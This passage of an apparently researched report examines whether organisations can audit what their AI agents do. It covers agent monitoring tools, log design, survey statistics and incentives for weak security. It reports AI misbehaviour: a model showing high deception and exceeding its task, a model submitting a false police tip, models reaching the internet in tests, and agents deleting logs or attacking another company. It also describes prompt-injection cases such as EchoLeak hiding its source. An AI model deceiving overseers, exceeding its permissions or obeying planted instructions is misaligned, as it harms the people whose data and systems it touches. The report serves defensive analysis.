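| 263 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds | 13 of 30 |
| 513 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds | 30 of 30 |

Data can be stolen very quickly. For example, an address lookup carried secret keys out of Claude Code, and such lookups can finish within a few dozen milliseconds.

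Monitoring also slowed the test jobs considerably. The shortest took 0.09 seconds without ExecWeave and 0.47 seconds with it, an increase of about 409 per cent. The longest went from 4.1 to 6.7 seconds, an increase of 62 per cent. These jobs did little except handle files and start programs, so monitoring would probably slow an agent less if it spends most of its time waiting for a model to respond.

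On Linux, ExecWeave has a stronger mode that traces individual file openings and connections instead of checking at intervals. Even this mode shows that a program opened a file, but not what it read. If a program opens a customer list and then contacts an unknown server, the graph contains both events but no evidence that the list left the computer. When a tool runs on someone else's server, ExecWeave records only the connection to it.

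Wong and Chen tried ExecWeave on one real set of agents, which ran on the AutoGen framework with a small local model. ExecWeave recorded all four model requests and matched all three agent references to a running program. The program was the same for all three, so the operating system's records alone could not have shown which agent did what.

An earlier system, AgentSight, already combined agent records with system activity. ExecWeave mainly adds a record of where the evidence for each link in its graph came from. An investigator can therefore see whether a link is an observation or a guess, which matters if the company later relies on it to dismiss someone or sue a supplier.

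### An audit entry with data labels

Chen and colleagues propose a more detailed log entry that would narrow the search for leaked data. Their sample entry for one tool call includes the user, the model version, the plan step the call belongs to, the permission that allowed the call and the rule that approved it. It also includes labels for the input and output data, and the later step that received the result.

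In the invoice example, the entry for the customer lookup would label the result as confidential and show that it went into the model call that wrote the Slack summary. An investigator could then list every message that customer 4471's data might have reached, even if fifty agents had been working in parallel. The list would be longer than necessary, since it relies on the same cautious assumption as information flow control, that whatever entered the context window may have come out again, but reading five messages is still much easier than reading all fifty.

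Chen and colleagues suggest limiting the private data in the log by storing hashes of the tool's inputs and results instead of the text. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and identical data always gives the same hash. If a stolen document turns up on a criminal forum, the company can compute its hash and check whether an agent retrieved that exact document.

Hashing doesn't help with paraphrases, because changing a single character produces a different hash. It also protects short values poorly. A four-digit customer number has only 10,000 possibilities, so anyone who obtained the log could hash them all and find the match, unless the company mixed a secret key into the calculation. The sample entry doesn't fully follow the advice, because it includes a file path in plain text next to the hash.

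The proposal is untested, and Chen and colleagues describe their templates as illustrative and unfit for direct use. Their review covers ten benchmarks for agent security, and none tests the breadth of an agent's audit records or how quickly an organisation recovers from an incident. This suggests that progress on audit records is hard to measure because researchers have no score for comparing logs equivalent to the share of attacks stopped, which they can use to compare defences.

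### Can the agent's reasoning serve as evidence?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some designs store that reasoning in a structured form. Wong and Chen mention AgentTrace, which AlSayyad and colleagues proposed for recording "cognitive" information alongside the agent's operations and context. The sample entry from Chen and colleagues has fields for the purpose of each step and the number of times the plan has changed since the user approved it.

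A structured record is easier for software to check than a long passage of reasoning. If a step's stated purpose is to look up one customer but the tool call requests eleven, software can raise an alarm by simply comparing the two. The six agencies recommend monitoring for such mismatches between stated intentions and behaviour. The reasoning can also show an investigator when an agent began to follow a planted instruction, which a list of tool calls might not reveal.

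An agent's explanation of an action comes from the same model as the action, so an attacker who can influence one may be able to influence the other. In the EchoLeak attack, text planted in a malicious email kept Copilot from naming that email as a source. The agencies also warn that some AI systems have given false information about their own actions. Even without an attacker or deception, an agent may draw on its model's training without making this clear in its answer.

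Even a complete archive of an agent's reasoning wouldn't establish what produced its actions. ExecWeave can preserve everything a provider supplies, but Wong and Chen point out that this gives no access to the model's hidden state. Some products show users only a summary of the reasoning, which is even less direct evidence of what produced an action.

Written reasoning is therefore more useful as a lead than as proof. Other records can sometimes show that it is false. If the model writes that it relied only on the customer's email, but the Slack message mentions a declined card that appears only in the Salesforce record, the explanation is wrong. If nothing in the message shows which source the model used, the investigator can't confirm the explanation. For this reason, the agencies advise organisations to compare agents' reports with system logs from several independent monitors.

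### What full recording costs

Storage is the most obvious problem with recording every model call in full. A model usually receives the whole conversation again at every step, so the trace can store the first message dozens of times. If each step adds *k* tokens and the task takes *n* steps, the trace holds *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens of input, of which only *k* × *n* are new.

If a monitoring tool records an agent's full context at every step, a task with 50 steps that each add 2,000 tokens produces a trace of 2.55 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. At about four bytes per token, the trace takes up roughly 10 megabytes, including 0.4 megabytes of new material. A company that ran 10,000 such tasks a day would store about 100 gigabytes a day, compared with 4 gigabytes if the tool recorded only the new tokens.

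Most of this is avoidable because a program can store each piece of text once and refer to it afterwards. ExecWeave can store content this way, and the agencies recommend storage-efficient logging for the same reason. System activity is harder to compress because most of it is new. ExecWeave's longest test job produced 12 megabytes of records in under seven seconds. A computer running such jobs continuously would produce more than 150 gigabytes a day, although few agents would work at that rate.

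Privacy is harder to fix with better engineering. A full trace of the invoice task contains the customer's email and payment history, and perhaps an employee's private remark to the agent. If the customer asks the company to delete her data, staff have to find it in the traces as well as in Salesforce. The traces may also leave the company, because many businesses send their telemetry to an outside monitoring service. The monitoring service Honeycomb tells customers that they can filter out sensitive content before the spans reach it. A company that doesn't filter its traces sends the data it is trying to track to one more place.

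The same archive would be valuable to a thief. Wong and Chen warn that full recordings can contain passwords, source code and file contents, and they treat the archive itself as sensitive data. Agent traces could contain even more keys than the support cases stolen in the Drift breach, since agents routinely handle credentials and internal documents.

The archive also has to be protected from the agent whose actions it records. The agencies describe a maintenance agent that is asked to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and does both because its permissions allow it. They recommend that agents not be permitted to write to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them. ExecWeave keeps a list of fingerprints that can reveal later changes to its records, but anyone able to alter both the records and the list could hide a change.

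A company that doesn't keep full logs permanently could still record the tool calls for every task, along with their inputs and the identifiers of the records they return. It could keep the full text for a few weeks in a restricted store. This would usually be enough to identify which customers an incident might affect, but the company would lose the exact wording of older conversations and couldn't rerun them. It might accept more storage and stricter access to keep a longer record for an agent that handles medical files, while the basic record is probably enough for one that books meeting rooms.

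### Records that nobody has checked

A 2026 case at Anthropic shows why full records are useful and how long a problem can remain in them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company searched its transcripts for cases where a model had reached the open internet during security tests. The instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found four such models and notified the outside parties the models had affected. It couldn't have run this search on records of only names and times.

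In another case, the people affected took longer to find out. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a task that involved inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders, where the model submitted a false tip, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. Anthropic informed the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

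Anthropic could still explain what the model had been doing, which suggests that it had a record of the run but was slow to notice and report the action. A rule that flagged every form a model submitted to an outside website might have alerted someone to the tip the same day, along with many harmless submissions. The six agencies recommend such automatic alerts because agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Most companies that use agents have far fewer specialists than Anthropic to read their logs.

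## What organisations say they can see

Security companies often survey businesses about how well they can follow their own AI agents. One of the largest of these surveys, published in October 2026, came from Illumio, which sells software that limits what computers and programs can connect to. The survey covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Seventy per cent said they had let AI take some decisions and actions that a person would have had to approve a year before. Only 49 per cent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

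The 70 per cent includes organisations that still require human sign-off for some agent actions, such as a company that now lets an agent reset passwords but reviews every payment.

In response to the survey's more general question about visibility, 84 per cent claimed to see how AI systems access their data and systems (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). At least 35 per cent must therefore have claimed general visibility without being able to audit every action. Both answers can be honest, because a security manager may know that the billing agent can reach Salesforce and Slack but have no way to list the customer records it opened last Tuesday.

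Even 49 per cent may be too high, because respondents can't report gaps they haven't noticed. In July 2025, a Microsoft customer could have said in good faith that it could audit everything Copilot did, even though the log was omitting files.

Sixty-two per cent of Illumio's respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. About a quarter said an agent had accessed data it shouldn't have.

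Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026) reports a much lower figure from the same month. In a survey by Salt Security, another security company, 12.5 per cent of respondents said they fully tracked their agents' actions. The difference must come from who answered and how they understood the question, because visibility can't have fallen by three-quarters within weeks. A company that stores every tool call without reviewing the records might say that it can audit everything but does not fully track its agents.

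### Akto's 79 per cent

*The AI Blind Spot* (BriefGlance, December 2025) reported that 79 per cent of enterprises could not fully see what their agents did, what data they accessed and which tools they used. The figure comes from Akto, which sells software for finding and controlling agents.

Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025) found that 21 per cent of organisations had a fully maintained, up-to-date inventory of their agents and MCP connections, and that 79 per cent lacked monitoring and a governance policy for agent permissions. The two figures add up to 100, so they may describe the same answers. In the headline of its press release, Akto turned the first figure into a claim that only 21 per cent of enterprises "have visibility".

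Akto's survey supports the claim that most respondents had no complete inventory of their agents, but not the broader claim about data access. A company could have a complete inventory and no record of what its agents did. It could also keep excellent logs for its main agents and miss one that the marketing team recently set up.

The sample was also small. Akto describes it as "100+", while BriefGlance refers to hundreds of security leaders. BriefGlance also reports results of 38.6, 23.8 and 31.7 per cent, which match 39, 24 and 32 people out of 101. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on 21 per cent would be about eight percentage points either way. Akto's sample probably wasn't random, since 94 per cent of the security leaders planned to evaluate a specialised agent security platform, which is what Akto sells.

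### Where the 86 per cent came from

*Flying blind* (SAP LeanIX, 2024) reports that 14 per cent of the IT professionals surveyed had a comprehensive overview of generative AI usage in their company. SAP LeanIX, which sells software for keeping track of a company's IT systems, surveyed 226 IT professionals among its customers between December 2023 and January 2024. Two-thirds were enterprise architects, who plan how those systems fit together. The widely repeated claim that 86 per cent of organisations can't see their AI data flows began as this finding, which was about AI usage rather than data flows.

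The other 86 per cent lacked a comprehensive overview, but many may have had a partial one. The published results don't cover data flows or agents, and the survey took place about ten months before Anthropic released MCP.

The wording changed in June 2025, when Kiteworks (2025), a seller of data protection software, wrote in a press release that 86 per cent of organisations "lack visibility into AI data flows". A footnote credits the LeanIX survey. Other publications give the number a different origin:

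- Kiteworks' *AI Data Security and Compliance Risk Report*, from the same month, credits Stanford University's AI Index.
- Kiteworks' *The 2025 AI Security Gap* (2025) presents it as if it came from Kiteworks' own survey of 461 professionals.
- Teramind's *Shadow AI Has Become a Behavioral Data-Movement Risk* labels it as research by Teramind, which sells monitoring software.

A briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, which had input from a Stanford research lab and more than 40 security executives, later repeated the figure. According to Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, the briefing puts the 86 per cent next to an estimate of 1,200 unofficial AI applications per company. Kiteworks uses the same pair of numbers, so the briefing probably took them from Kiteworks, directly or through someone else. The description of the second number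 has changed too. In Varonis' *State of Data Security* (2025), the 1,200 are unofficial apps of every kind, not just AI.

The 86 per cent should therefore not be used as evidence about agents or data flows.

### Other questions about agents

Other surveys asked about agents more directly. Backslash Security's *2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026) summarises a survey that Backslash sponsored. An instructor at SANS, a security training institute, wrote up the survey. SAP LeanIX (2026) surveyed IT professionals again, this time about agents. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a survey by Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud.

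| Sponsor and date | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumio, October 2026 | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Seeing and auditing every agent action | 49% can |
| Akto, December 2025 | Just over 100 security leaders and architects | Complete, current inventory of agents and MCP connections | 21% have one |
| SAP LeanIX, 2026 | More than 200 IT professionals | Visibility into agents' performance | 17% have it |
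| Backslash Security, 2026 | 536 security practitioners | Seeing where AI runs or what it can reach | 63% cannot |
| Arkose Labs, February 2026 | 300 enterprise leaders | Proving that an agent caused an incident | 26% very confident |

Arkose's question comes closest to what an investigator needs to know. But the other 74 per cent may include people who were fairly confident, so the result doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies would fail.

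A year earlier, 56 per cent gave the same answer in the SANS survey. Enterprise DNA reports a similar trend in surveys by AvePoint, a data management company. The share of organisations that couldn't tell whether their employees used unapproved generative AI tools rose from 6.3 per cent in 2025 to 17.6 per cent in 2026. Visibility may have got worse as AI spread, or security staff may have become more aware of what they were missing, which would be an improvement even though it makes the figures look worse.

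### Counting tools instead of asking people

Reco, which sells software for finding and controlling the apps and agents a company uses, reported in August 2026 that four in five AI tools ran without oversight from the IT department. The figure comes from anonymised records of actual use that Reco's software collected at 62 large enterprises, according to *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds* (Lagonsin, 2026). An earlier Reco study, described in *New Study Reveals 400+ Days of Hidden AI Tool Usage Across Enterprises* (Bailiff-Gush, 2025), used the company's own monitoring data and the audit logs of its customers' cloud software.

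This method can find tools that a manager has never heard of, and it doesn't depend on the manager's memory or confidence. It still misses anything outside the systems Reco monitors, such as an employee's copy of OpenClaw on a personal laptop. The companies are Reco's customers, and may have bought its software because they already suspected a problem.

The four-in-five figure is a share of tools and does not measure how much they are used. SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* explains that Reco counts browser extensions and MCP servers as AI tools. Suppose a company approves two AI tools with 500 users each, and its employees install eight others with five users each. Eight of the ten tools would lack approval, but they would have only 40 of the 1,040 users, or less than 4 per cent. Some unapproved tools have far more users. In Reco's 2025 study, OpenAI's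 products had more than 10,000 users and made up 53 per cent of unapproved AI use.

Reco's *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026) also reports 414 unapproved AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-size companies. Records from 62 large enterprises couldn't by themselves produce a figure for smaller companies, and Reco's summary doesn't explain how Reco calculated it. Muncaster (2026), in *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*, calls the figure an estimate.

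For another part of the report, Reco examined 500 published MCP servers and found that 62 per cent could both read local files and reach the internet. Other researchers could repeat this work because the software is public. However, the 62 per cent figure measures what the servers can do, not how many companies run them or can see their activity.

Surveys of employees fall between these measurements and the surveys of managers in reliability, because employees know which tools they use but may not admit it. In a survey in the United States and Britain, 49 per cent of employees said they used AI tools their employer hadn't approved, according to Stojan. BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft, commissioned the survey. In November 2025, the security company UpGuard put the share at 80 per cent of employees worldwide, according to TechIntelPro's *UpGuard Report* (2025). UpGuard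 also found that 68 per cent of security leaders, who answer many of the other surveys, used unapproved AI tools themselves.

### How far to trust the answers

Nearly all these sponsors sell products that promise to reduce the problem they measured. The answers can still be true, but the sponsors' commercial interest affects which questions they ask and which results they put in the headline. Illumio, for example, could have led with the 84 per cent who claimed visibility.

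"Full visibility" can mean a list of agents, a record of their tool calls or the ability to follow a customer's data to its destination. Almost no company has full visibility in the strictest sense, because even a complete trace can't show what a model did with the data in its context window. A respondent who understands this might report less visibility than a less informed colleague at the same company.

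In a survey for Cequence Security, a supplier of security for AI agents, the research firm EMA questioned 202 decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, according to TechInformed. Cequence Security reports that 94 per cent were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 per cent gave agents least-privilege access. At least 61 per cent were therefore confident without giving agents least-privilege access. If organisations are similarly overconfident about monitoring, the visibility figures are too high.

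Other distortions could make the figures too low. Words such as "every" and "fully" exclude a company with one small gap, and a security manager who wants a larger budget has a reason to describe the situation as bad. The published results don't show which effect is larger.

Some of the data also looks oddly uniform. Kiteworks reports that 17 per cent of its 461 respondents didn't know how much of the data going to AI tools was private, and it gives the same figure for seven of eight industries and 16 per cent for the eighth. If each respondent belonged to one industry, the groups would average fewer than 60 people, and chance alone would typically move each result by about five points. Kiteworks treats the uniformity as a sign that no industry is safe, but a more likely explanation is that the industry figures aren't independent, perhaps because respondents could choose several industries.

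Part of the gap comes from how organisations keep track of their data, and has little to do with agents. *Nearly two-thirds of companies have lost track of their data* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a finding by the technology company Thales that only 34 per cent of organisations know where all their data is. A company that doesn't know where it keeps its customer records can't tell which of them an agent could reach, however good the agent's log is.

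### Evidence from public bodies and universities

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by six government agencies, also says that agents are hard to log thoroughly, but this is expert judgement and comes without a percentage. For the AI Agent Index, university researchers often couldn't tell whether business customers can see a trace of each run. That fits the surveys, although the Index concerns what developers publish, not what deployers can see.

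Stanford contributors give the 86 per cent figure in the AIUC-1 briefing some authority, but they don't make it independent, because it still appears to come from LeanIX's customers. These surveys measure how confident companies feel. A university or statistics agency could improve on them by drawing a random sample of companies and testing whether each can reconstruct one recent agent task from its own logs.

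### Which figures hold up

Security staff's survey answers suggest that many organisations that use agents can't fully reconstruct what those agents did. Sponsors with different products and differently worded questions got broadly the same result, which is consistent with the technical gaps in current monitoring tools. The size of the problem is much less certain. Depending on the survey, between 12.5 and 49 per cent of respondents claimed a complete view of their agents' actions, and some of them were probably mistaken.

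Several figures look comparable but measure different things:

| Figures | Why they can't be compared |
|---|---|
| Illumio's 49% and Akto's 21% | The first is about auditing actions, the second about listing agents |
| Illumio's 49% and BlackFog's 49% | The first is a share of organisations that can audit agents, the second a share of employees who use unapproved tools |
| SAP LeanIX's 14% in 2024 and 17% in 2026 | The first is about generative AI usage, the second about agents' performance |
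| Reco's 80% and UpGuard's 80% | The first is a share of tools, the second a share of employees |
| Reco's 269 unapproved tools per 1,000 employees in 2025 and 414 in 2026 | The first covers companies with 11 to 50 employees, the second small and mid-size companies generally |

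## Why security comes second: the explanations tested against the cases

In Illumio's survey, 62 per cent of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. The survey doesn't show why. Developers may be racing to release first, or buyers may be unable to judge security and so won't pay for it. Users may dislike interruptions, and developers may leave security to deployers. Some of the technical problems may have no solution yet. These explanations can all be true at once, but they need different remedies, and none fits every case.

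### The race to release first

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical problems do. He pointed to three features of software markets that reward speed. Many products become more valuable as more people use them. The first copy is expensive to make and later copies cost almost nothing, so price competition alone would push revenue towards zero. Switching products is costly, so early customers tend to stay. Markets with these features often end up with one dominant firm, and a company that spends an extra year on security may arrive too late. Anderson called "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational behaviour in such markets.

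Platform owners have a further reason to put security off. They need other developers to build for the platform, and mandatory security makes that work harder. Anderson used this to explain why Microsoft shipped Windows 95 and 98 with little security. It also fits the Model Context Protocol, which, like any connection standard, is of little use until many people adopt it. Its maintainers recommended automatic registration because manual registration would create friction.

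The theory fits agents less well in other ways. Every task an agent performs uses computing power, so serving each extra customer adds a significant cost. A shared protocol may also make switching easier, since a company can connect the same tools to a different agent.

The cases also give mixed support to the explanation that companies put security second because they are competing to release first. Perplexity and OpenAI released Comet and ChatGPT Agent eight days apart, which looks like a race, but only OpenAI's product had documented approval steps and isolation. OpenClaw began as a free personal project with no sales to lose. Competition also can't explain why Microsoft apparently left the gap in Copilot's audit log open for a year after Zenity's demonstration, because Copilot was already on sale.

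### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI decided for safety reasons not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October 2026. It confirmed the decision on 28 September, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

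*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence helps to sell an agent, so OpenAI was holding back something customers would probably have wanted.

OpenAI had already paused some work on Astra in August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the break-in at Hugging Face by its own agents and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in the company's safety rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the shift towards safety would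 have a cost but be worth it to maintain confidence in US developers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

These decisions show that a company can resist competitive pressure, but OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to be careful. It faced much more scrutiny than a small company that sells an invoice agent. Its agents had recently attacked another company, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the September announcement. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI had postponed its GPT-5.6 models after the US government raised cybersecurity concerns (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

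OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, and that its own pause weakened its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, while it and OpenAI both prepared to sell shares to the public. Altman told staff that OpenAI might seek coordination with other developers, but Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* notes that an industry-wide agreement could face antitrust challenges.

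The decision also concerned how a model behaves, so it is weaker evidence about the permissions, default settings and logs around a model, which caused most of the trouble in the eight cases.

### An illustration: when a three-month delay pays

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer can release an agent now or spend three more months securing it. The delay would cost the developer $6 million in revenue and cut the chance of a serious breach from 10 to 4 per cent. A serious breach would cost the developer, its customers and the people whose data leaked a total of $150 million.

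The delay would therefore prevent 0.06 × $150 million, or $9 million, in expected breach costs. That is more than the $6 million in lost revenue, but the developer counts only the costs it would pay itself. If its share of those costs is *s*, it gains from the delay only when *s* × $9 million is more than $6 million, so *s* must be above two-thirds.

The last column of the table assumes that rivals delay as well. Fewer customers then go elsewhere, so the developer loses only $2 million.

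| Developer's share of breach costs | Breach costs it avoids | Result if it delays alone | Result if rivals delay too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.9 million | −$5.1 million | −$1.1 million |
| 30% | $2.7 million | −$3.3 million | +$0.7 million |
| 50% | $4.5 million | −$1.5 million | +$2.5 million |
| 67% | $6.0 million | about zero | +$4.0 million |
| 90% | $8.1 million | +$2.1 million | +$6.1 million |

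When rivals also wait, the delay becomes profitable at a share of about 22 per cent instead of 67. Coordination and liability can therefore partly substitute for each other.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Revenue overstates the loss, because the developer also doesn't have to pay for the computing its customers would have used. If that computing would have cost half the revenue, the threshold for a developer acting alone falls to one-third. But if early customers stay for years, the developer loses far more than three months' revenue.

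The length of the delay matters even more. A one-week delay would cost about $460,000. If that week's work prevented half of the $9 million, the delay would be worthwhile even for a developer that bore only about 10 per cent of breach costs. Some of the fixes in the eight cases were small. OpenClaw's developers, for instance, corrected the proxy fault in the same week that use of the program took off. A race to market is a poor explanation for leaving out a fix this small. More likely, the developer didn't know about the flaw or expected to bear almost none of the cost of a breach.

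Some security problems barely improve with more time. If three months of work cut the chance of a breach only from 10 to 8 per cent, the delay would prevent $3 million in breach costs on average. Even a developer that had to pay all the costs of a breach would lose money by waiting.

### Buyers who can't tell good from bad

A developer that spends longer on security can recover some of the cost if customers will pay more for a safer product. George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, explains why customers may not pay more. In Anderson's version, a town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which cars are good but buyers don't, so buyers offer the average of $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000 and only bad cars are sold.

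Someone buying an agent can judge what it does more easily than how secure it is. A demonstration shows whether the agent can handle a disputed invoice, but not whether a planted instruction could make it send out other customers' records. The AI Agent Index supports this explanation best, since it found no internal safety results for 25 of 30 products. Copilot Studio's customers also couldn't have allowed for its missing log entries, because Microsoft stated in its documentation that the entries existed.

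But Akerlof's model assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, and a developer may not know how well its agent will resist the next prompt injection attack. The model also predicts that good products disappear, yet Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, which have some of the fullest safety documentation in the index, are still on sale. OpenClaw also fits the model badly, because its code was public and anyone could inspect it for weaknesses, yet people installed it anyway. Most of them probably couldn't have judged the code, but some will have known about the risks and decided the agent was worth them.

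Independent testing is the usual remedy, and Anderson explains how it can fail. Under the Orange Book, an early US scheme, the government tested products that it was going to rely on itself. A later European scheme made the seller pay the tester, which encouraged sellers to look for the tester who would ask the fewest questions. Anderson worked on about half a dozen disputed cases under that scheme's successor and found none of the results satisfactory. Sellers also normally choose and pay the auditors who write compliance reports such as SOC 2.

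Buyers also have bad incentives. Anderson observes that managers often choose a well-known supplier even when they know its product is inferior, because they are less likely to lose their jobs if something goes wrong. They are paying for the supplier's reputation, which may have little to do with security.

Developers do advertise security when they have good test results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a comparison with OpenAI's Codex that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in Claude Code's automatic approval mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in the equivalent mode of Codex.

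A buyer can learn something from this result, but Anderson's warning about sellers who pay for tests applies. The test also left out the protections in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI had updated its approval mode by the time Anthropic published. Even if all 720 attempts had been independent, a score of zero would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent. Because they were repeated runs of 72 scenarios, they were not independent, and the true rate could be higher.

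### Users who approve almost everything

Anthropic's article also gives unusually detailed figures on how people respond to permission requests. Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this setting "purposefully conservative" but says it prevents users from starting a large task and walking away.

| What Claude Code users did, mid-2026 | Share |
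|---|---|
| Permission requests approved | 97% |
| Proposed plans rejected | 39% |
| Interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed | 25% |
| Active command-line users who wrote a rule to let some shell commands run without asking | 49.5% |
| Users who had bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |

Most commands are harmless, so a 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice the dangerous ones. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

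Testers also became less attentive with repetition, stopping about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier that examines each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers caught only 6 that the classifier missed, so using both would have blocked 943 and still let 110 through.

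The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result. Users on its team and enterprise plans who adopted the automatic mode produced about 25 per cent more proposed code changes, though keen users may have been the first to adopt it.

Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in automatic mode. A model graded the sessions, and people who choose different modes may also give their agents different work.

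Anthropic began making the automatic mode the default for individual and team customers on 14 August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Asking for approval at every step is stricter, but if people switch it off, a weaker rule that they leave on can protect them better. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* had faced the same problem at work, where colleagues hated watching for approval requests and the company considered skipping them too dangerous to allow.

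The explanation that users are impatient with interruptions fits several cases. OpenClaw's sandbox is off unless the user enables it, and HubSpot's customers can let an agent run without approval. Users do still accept some control, since they turned down 39 per cent of agents' plans. Reviewing a plan lets them make one meaningful decision instead of dozens of dull ones about individual commands.

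The wish to avoid interrupting users does not explain other cases. EchoLeak needed images from unknown websites, which few Copilot users would have missed if they had been blocked. A complete audit log interrupts nobody, and neither does the address restriction that protected Okta in the Drift breach, though Okta's administrators needed considerable effort to set it up.

### Leaving the work to the deployer

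Anderson expects trouble whenever the party that could protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. His best example is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they used the money more effectively.

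This incentive fits the agent cases better than any other. The Model Context Protocol makes authorization optional for whoever builds a server. Microsoft's FIDES protects only agents whose developers switch it on. Salesforce could restrict a connected application to approved addresses, but each customer had to configure this. In each case, somebody else bears much of the harm if a deployer or developer makes the wrong choice.

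Sometimes the deployer is the right party to decide. HubSpot can't know which of a customer's records are confidential, and a public weather server doesn't need a login. The explanation also fails for EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed on its own servers without asking customers to do anything.

Still, deployers can't always do what others expect of them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies tell organisations to limit and monitor their agents, but also warn that the available security tools have gaps, standards are immature, and governance methods made for people don't always suit agents. A small company may therefore follow all the advice it can and remain exposed.

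Two European Union laws shift some of the responsibility. The AI Act covers AI systems according to how they are used, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including software.

| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: build high-risk systems so that they log events automatically | Developer | 2 August 2026 in the 2024 text |
| AI Act: keep those logs for at least six months | Developer and deployer, each for the logs it controls | 2 August 2026 in the 2024 text |
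| Cyber Resilience Act: report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours | Manufacturer | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: ship secure default settings, fix flaws during the support period and record access to data | Manufacturer | 11 December 2027 |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The delay would not affect many deployers, because agents like the one that answers invoice disputes would not normally count as high-risk. The company in that example would have no duty under these provisions to log its agent's actions, although data protection law would still apply to the customer's records.

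The Cyber Resilience Act is closer to what was needed in the eight cases. It requires products to have secure default settings and to record access to data, though users can opt out of the recording. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the earlier illustration, a likely fine would have a similar effect to a larger share of breach costs.

Many agents, including some in the eight cases, could also fall partly or wholly outside the Act. It generally doesn't cover services that customers use entirely through a website, although it covers online functions that a product needs in order to work. It mostly exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially, and foundations that support such software have lighter duties.

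The EU gained separate powers in August 2026 to inspect AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, according to an article on US congressman Ted Lieu's website. Those powers cover models, so they don't give a deployer a right to better logs from the company that built its agent.

### Problems without a known fix

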